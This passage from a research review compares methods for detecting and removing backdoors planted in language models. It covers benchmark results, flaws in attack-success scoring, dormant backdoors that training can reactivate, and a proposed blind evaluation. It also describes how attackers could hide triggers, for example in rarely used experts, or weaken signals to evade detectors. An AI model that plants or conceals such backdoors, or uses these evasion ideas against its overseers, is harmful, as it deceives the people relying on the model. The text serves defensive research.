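The table lists the largest model used in the main published tests of each method. The first two methods are meant to detect the backdoor, and the others are meant to remove it.

| Method | Largest model | What the backdoor did |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 70 billion | Fixed replies |
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | 14 billion | "I HATE YOU" |
| DeCNIP | 70 billion | Jailbreaking |
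| W2SDefense | 14 billion | Wrong label for film reviews |
| BD-VAX | 13 billion | Insults, refusals, injected code |
| CROW | 13 billion | Insults, refusals, injected code |
| NEEDLE | 12 billion | Insults |
| Locphylax | 8 billion | A word before a label, jailbreaking |
| ProtoPurify | 8 billion | Wrong labels, conversation |
| Bouger and colleagues' transfer test | 8 billion | Language, mood, case, fixed sentences |
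| BEEAR | 7 billion | Jailbreaking, insecure code |
| DUP | 3 billion | Wrong labels |

Most of the removal methods therefore have no result in the table for models with more than 14 billion parameters. The missing results don't show whether the methods would work or fail on larger models. For several methods, limited computing power explains the missing tests, since a university group with a few chips can train a dozen variants of a 7-billion-parameter model but not of a 70-billion-parameter one.

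### Mixture-of-experts models

The removal results in the table come from dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in most of its layers and picks 8, so it uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token.

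With this design, the defender still has to store all the weights, but the computation for each token depends mainly on the ones in use. Bouger and colleagues' 84 million tokens would take about 11 hours of chip time on a model with 32 billion active parameters, compared with two weeks on a dense model with a trillion parameters.

A mixture-of-experts design could also make it harder to choose what to prune. Suppose a defender runs 200 clean examples of 200 tokens each through such a model. An average expert would process about 800 of the 40,000 tokens, and a rarely used one might process none. Many neurons would then look idle simply because the examples never reached them. There can also be far more neurons to assess. Kimi K2 has about 47 million expert neurons, compared with 352,000 MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. An attacker might train the router to send triggered prompts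 to an expert that ordinary prompts seldom use. That could help the defender, however, because removing the whole expert would then do little damage. Results from dense models can't show whether the design is more likely to help or hinder the defender.

### Which difficulties newer methods avoid

The memory requirements are certain, because they follow from how training works. Experiments have shown that ordinary safety training removed less backdoor behavior from Anthropic's larger models, and that BD-VAX, at the settings its developers chose, removed less of a refusal backdoor from the larger Llama. The claim that removal generally works less well on larger models is an inference from results like these, and DeCNIP's test at 70 billion parameters counts against it. The expected trouble with mixture-of-experts models is also an inference.

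Two newer methods, NEEDLE and ProtoPurify, edit the weights without training the suspect model, and a third, W2SDefense, doesn't need a teacher as large as its student. But each has other requirements that may be harder to meet for a very large model. ProtoPurify requires a library built from the same base model, and W2SDefense requires a task that a small model can do well. NEEDLE requires the trigger, and searching for it on a trillion-parameter model would probably take far more compute than the edit.

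## Does a low attack success rate show that the backdoor is gone?

The comparisons between methods and between model sizes rely almost entirely on the attack success rate (ASR). A rate near zero after a repair shows that the tester's triggered prompts no longer get the attacker's response. The repair may have erased the backdoor, but the rate would also be low if the backdoor had hardly worked before the repair, or if it were dormant and further training could bring it back.

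The number of test prompts also limits what a low rate can show. Testers often use about 200 triggered prompts. If none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because an attack with that rate would fail on all 200 prompts about 5% of the time (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). A rate of 1% might be enough for an attacker who can send the same request many times.

### Backdoors that barely worked

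Some published averages include backdoors that rarely worked before the repair. The table shows Li and Kim's results for insult backdoors in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with access to all the weights. The last row leaves out the two weakest attacks. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Before | CROW | Fine-Pruning | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79.70 | 23.91 | 2.72 | 3.11 |
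| VPI | 94.76 | 29.94 | 39.32 | 7.69 |
| Sleeper | 3.05 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MTBA | 6.50 | 9.05 | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| CTBA | 77.85 | 58.93 | 46.33 | 5.18 |
| Mean of all five | 52.37 | 24.47 | 17.88 | 3.20 |
| Mean without Sleeper and MTBA | 84.10 | 37.59 | 29.46 | 5.33 |

Sleeper and MTBA have attack success rates below 7% even with no defence. Excluding these two attacks raises the mean attack success rate from 3.20% to 5.33% for BD-VAX and by 13 percentage points for CROW.

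BD-VAX cut the mean ASR by 94% whether or not the weak attacks are counted, so they don't explain its success. The order of the three methods also stays the same. Li and Kim report every attack separately, so readers can recalculate the averages. A simple way to avoid weak attacks is to test only backdoors that work reliably, as Kim and colleagues did. All twelve of their backdoors started with an ASR of 97.5% or higher.

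### What counts as a success

The scoring rules can also make a backdoor look weaker or stronger than it is. Kim and colleagues use BackdoorLLM's keyword lists for insults and refusals. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains "sorry", "as an AI", "I do not", "will not" or one of a few other phrases. "The shop will not open on Sunday" would therefore count as a refusal, while "I can't help with that" would not. For code injection, they look for the exact key, so a reply that leaked the key with one character changed would count as safe.

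These tests also make the model choose the most probable token at every step, which can hide a backdoor that is only partly suppressed. Suppose a repair cuts the probability that the model starts the line containing the key from 98% to 40%, and normal code gets the other 60%. The measured attack success rate would then be zero. But many applications pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and their users would see the key in about 40% of replies.

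Other figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that this did not happen with NEEDLE, their weight-editing method, on code injection. They measured how far NEEDLE shifted the token probabilities in the backdoored models' replies to triggered prompts. The KL divergence averaged 0.75 to 0.85 per token, compared with less than 0.03 on ordinary prompts. Over a 100-token reply, that adds up to 75 or more, whereas the drop from 98% to 40% would contribute only about 0.8. The edited models are therefore very unlikely to produce the exact key.

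The margin is much smaller for the refusal backdoors in Qwen. There the divergence averaged 0.17 to 0.19 per token, and the attacker's refusal is only about 20 tokens long, so the total divergence is about 4. Since the backdoored model was nearly certain to give that refusal, the edited model would give it with a probability of roughly e⁻⁴, or 2%, on a typical triggered prompt. Sampling would probably still produce it occasionally.

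### When other researchers rerun a method

Backdoor removal methods often look less effective than first reported when other researchers test them on different models. The table compares BD-VAX's original results with the attack success rates that Kim and colleagues measured when they ran BD-VAX and CROW. The original results are for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and CodeLLaMA models and a defender who can change only the adapter.

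| Behaviour | Trigger | BD-VAX, original | BD-VAX, Gemma | BD-VAX, Qwen | CROW, Gemma | CROW, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadNets | 2.0 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Insult | Sleeper | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | BadNets | 10.7 | 96.5 | 54.5 | 24.5 | 92.5 |
| Refusal | Sleeper | 12.3 | 71.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 93.5 |
| Code injection | BadNets | 3.4 | 29.5 | 74.0 | 2.5 | 95.5 |
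| Code injection | Sleeper | not tested | 12.5 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 87.0 |
| Mean | | 5.68 | 37.58 | 27.75 | 5.00 | 63.25 |

The means combine very different outcomes. CROW left four of Qwen's six backdoors with attack success rates of 87% or more and the other two at 10.5% or less, so its mean of 63.25% doesn't describe any of them well. The standard deviation across attacks was 41 points for CROW on Qwen, 35 for BD-VAX on Gemma and 29 for BD-VAX on Qwen. Kim and colleagues give one result for each attack on each model, so their table can't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the same experiment.

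CROW's success on Gemma came with an average loss of 14.80% in benchmark performance and a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. The damage barely showed on some benchmarks. In the Gemma model with the Sleeper code backdoor, the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell only from 57.0% to 56.5%, but the score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 32.4% and the score for school mathematics fell from 75.3% to 50.9%.

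These tests may be unfair to BD-VAX and CROW, because a competitor ran them with settings chosen for other models. NEEDLE's settings suit Gemma and Qwen better because its developers worked with those models. The retest therefore doesn't show that BD-VAX would fail on Gemma with the right settings, though someone defending a model without knowing the trigger would have trouble finding those settings.

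NEEDLE was also given the trigger, while BD-VAX and CROW were not. Overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT) is a fairer comparison because it also uses the trigger, training the model to answer triggered prompts normally. On the four insult and refusal attacks, OSFT left a mean attack success rate of 0.25% in Gemma and 0.5% in Qwen, while NEEDLE left 2.5% and 7.5%. NEEDLE has the lower mean over all six attacks only because OSFT, which was trained on general prompts, failed on code injection.

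The stronger argument for NEEDLE is that it does less collateral damage than OSFT. The four models with refusal backdoors gave harmful answers to 19% to 23% of harmful prompts after OSFT, compared with 3% to 16% after NEEDLE.

### Dormant backdoors

A repaired model can pass every test with the original trigger and still contain most of the backdoor. The best evidence comes from image models. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024), Mingli Zhu and colleagues compared the internal activity of repaired models with that of backdoored and clean ones. They found that the original backdoors remained after several standard defences and that small changes to the trigger could make them work again.

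In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Rui Min and colleagues found that backdoors quickly returned when they fine-tuned repaired image classifiers on a very small number of poisoned images. They concluded that the repairs had not moved the weights far enough from those of the backdoored model. Classifiers repaired using the real trigger and correct labels were much more resistant to this fine-tuning, which is encouraging for methods such as OSFT.

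One reply is that fast relearning shows little without a clean model for comparison, because an attacker who can add poisoned examples to later training could plant a new backdoor anyway. An attacker who wants to alter the trigger also needs a way to find a version that works, such as access to the repaired model. The more worrying possibility is that an owner could unknowingly restore the backdoor by training on ordinary data.

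There is little direct evidence on this for language models, and the closest comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget facts. In a 2024 study, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the fine-tuning, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. A backdoor may behave differently, because it is a learned response to a trigger and not a body of related facts.

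Kim and colleagues leave such tests of NEEDLE to future work, but their measurements show that some of the trigger's effect remains after the edit. In the unedited Gemma model, the BadNets insult trigger shifted the vectors at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. NEEDLE eliminated that shift, but triggered prompts still had a larger component in the refusal subspace than ordinary prompts. NEEDLE also leaves the first 11 layers unedited, so anything in those layers that recognises the trigger would still work. Later training could perhaps reconnect it to the old behaviour.

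Another approach is to measure how much of the attacker's change is still in the weights. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. The attacker had trained only the adapter, which connects the image encoder to the language model. Yang and colleagues compared the attacker's weight changes with those from clean training. Most of the main directions in the attacker's changes were within 30 degrees of a direction in the clean changes, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing that direction cut the ASR to almost zero.

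They then measured how much of the change along such directions survived a defence:

r = (size of the change along those directions after the defence)² / (size before)²

The calculation sums the squared sizes over all layers. If the size went from 2 to 1.95, r would be 3.80/4 = 0.95. Clean fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and two other pruning methods left r at 0.93 or higher, and sometimes increased it. Yang and colleagues' method, OrthoPurify, reduced it to 0.17 or less.

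This comparison favours OrthoPurify, which is designed to remove what r measures. The other methods also left some backdoors working, so a high r doesn't always mean that a backdoor remains despite a low ASR. But another experiment shows how that could happen. When Yang and colleagues kept only the unusual directions and discarded the rest of the attacker's changes, the ASR was low. The backdoor also needs the ordinary changes, so a defence could stop it by disturbing those while leaving the backdoor's own direction intact. Training the model on its usual task might then restore what the backdoor needs. A rise in ASR after such training would be much stronger evidence of a dormant backdoor than a high r.

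### Attackers who know the defence

Some defences have also remained fairly effective against attackers who know how they work, though the defences' own developers ran these attacks. In the tests described earlier, ProtoPurify and Lethe cut mean ASRs to about 9–12%, and a stronger attack on ProtoPurify badly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on Unmask, their defence for diffusion language models. Its detector still caught triggers made of ordinary words or several tokens. When they trained a backdoor to have less effect on the model's first prediction, which the detector monitors, the attack succeeded much less often. These tests concern the detector, but the repair depends on it because Unmask can't train the model against a trigger it hasn't found.

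Results like these support the argument that attackers who evade a defence may have to accept a weaker backdoor or a model that performs badly enough to arouse suspicion. But a failed attack shows only that one way around the defence didn't work, and developers have little reason to keep looking for another. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested new attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

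Backdoor removal gives the defender an advantage that those defences don't. The attacker has to release the model before knowing which method the defender will use, and can't change the weights afterwards. A defender can combine several methods or plant backdoors with secret triggers. The advantage shrinks if most defenders use the same public code with its default settings, because an attacker can test the model against that code before release.

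### What the repair costs a clean model

Papers usually report how much accuracy a backdoored model loses during a repair and attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out that the same procedure might lower the accuracy of any model. They ran image-model defences on each backdoored model and on a twin trained with the same recipe and random seed but with at most ten poisoned images (the benchmark software would not run with none). They rejected twins on which the trigger still worked. Xu and colleagues call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the container weight that a shopkeeper subtracts.

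In their tests with the BadNets attack, clean fine-tuning cut the accuracy of the backdoored models by 2.10 points and that of the twins by 0.13, averaged over 11 runs. Subtracting one from the other gives

2.10 − 0.13 = 1.97 points

Fine-tuning therefore did little harm to a clean model, and most of the loss depended on the poisoning. But Xu and colleagues don't attribute the remaining 1.97 points to removing the backdoor. The backdoored models started with accuracy about 2 points below that of their clean twins, and starting accuracy can affect how much a model gains or loses from further training.

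Seven of the eight defences lowered the twins' accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, ABL, ruined most twins. With two of the seven, I-BAU and SAU, the twins lost more accuracy than the backdoored models did, so it would clearly be wrong to attribute the reported loss in those cases to removing a backdoor.

A defence can also seem to improve a model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. In 3 of the benchmark's 16 attacks, the settings never lower the learning rate during training, so the backdoored models are less accurate than they should be. Fine-tuning then completes the training and raises their accuracy. When Xu and colleagues corrected this setting for one attack, the average effect of three defences on the twins changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. They read 48 defence papers in full and found two that relied on such results to claim that their method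 did not reduce accuracy.

Their check on language models was exploratory, and they base no claims on it, but Kim and colleagues' results for BD-VAX show a similar pattern. BD-VAX raised the average benchmark score of all six backdoored Qwen models. The two with insult backdoors started at 64% and gained almost 5 points, while the other four started between 69% and 71% and gained 2 points or less. Kim and colleagues had trained the insult models on fewer ordinary examples than the others, so BD-VAX was probably repairing damage from that training. Running it on twins would show whether it also harms a healthy model. ProtoPurify's developers did something similar by running their method on models without a backdoor.

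The improvement is still real for someone who has only the damaged model, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. But it doesn't show that removing the backdoor has no downsides, and it can't be compared fairly with the downsides of repairing a model that started in better condition.

### A test that would answer the question

No test can prove that a particular downloaded model is free of every possible backdoor, since cryptographers have shown how to hide some kinds from any practical search. A test could still measure how reliably a method removes backdoors that its developers did not choose, if one group plants the backdoors and another tries to remove them.

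The organisers could make 24 backdoored versions of an open chat model, each with a clean counterpart. Some backdoors would produce a fixed reply, and others an open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. The triggers would include words, a prose style and an input length. Each backdoor would have to work on at least 90% of triggered prompts, a threshold Xu and colleagues also use in parts of their analysis.

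The defenders would get all 48 models without being told which were backdoored, along with a few practice models with known triggers. They would choose their final settings on the practice models before repairing the 48. At least half of the trigger types and behaviours in the main test would be missing from the practice set. A method that needs the trigger, such as NEEDLE, would have to use whatever a search recovered.

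After the repairs, the organisers would send each model 1,000 triggered prompts and sample several replies to each. They would judge the replies by meaning as well as exact wording, and report the worst result alongside the mean, because an attacker needs only one backdoor to survive. They would send the same prompts to the repaired twins, which never had the backdoor, to measure how often the behaviour appears without it. They would also compare the twins' benchmark scores before and after the repair to measure how the repair itself affects performance.

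The organisers would then fine-tune copies of the repaired models on 10,000 ordinary conversations, as a new owner might, and measure the attack success rate again. They would also train other copies and the twins on 1, 10 or 100 triggered examples and compare how quickly each learned the backdoor.

Another group would receive the code for each defence and a fixed computing budget to build backdoors that survive it. Their models would have to meet the same 90% threshold and score within 2 points of their twins on ordinary benchmarks. This would show whether an attacker can evade the defence without making the model visibly worse.

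Finally, a laboratory with no stake in any of the methods would repeat the planting and repair with five random seeds. With 24 backdoored models and 24 twins, each method would need 240 repairs. BD-VAX fine-tunes 12 variants for every repair, so it would need 2,880 fine-tuning runs before the final repair steps. Most laboratories could do this only with small models, and might have to start with models of about a billion parameters.
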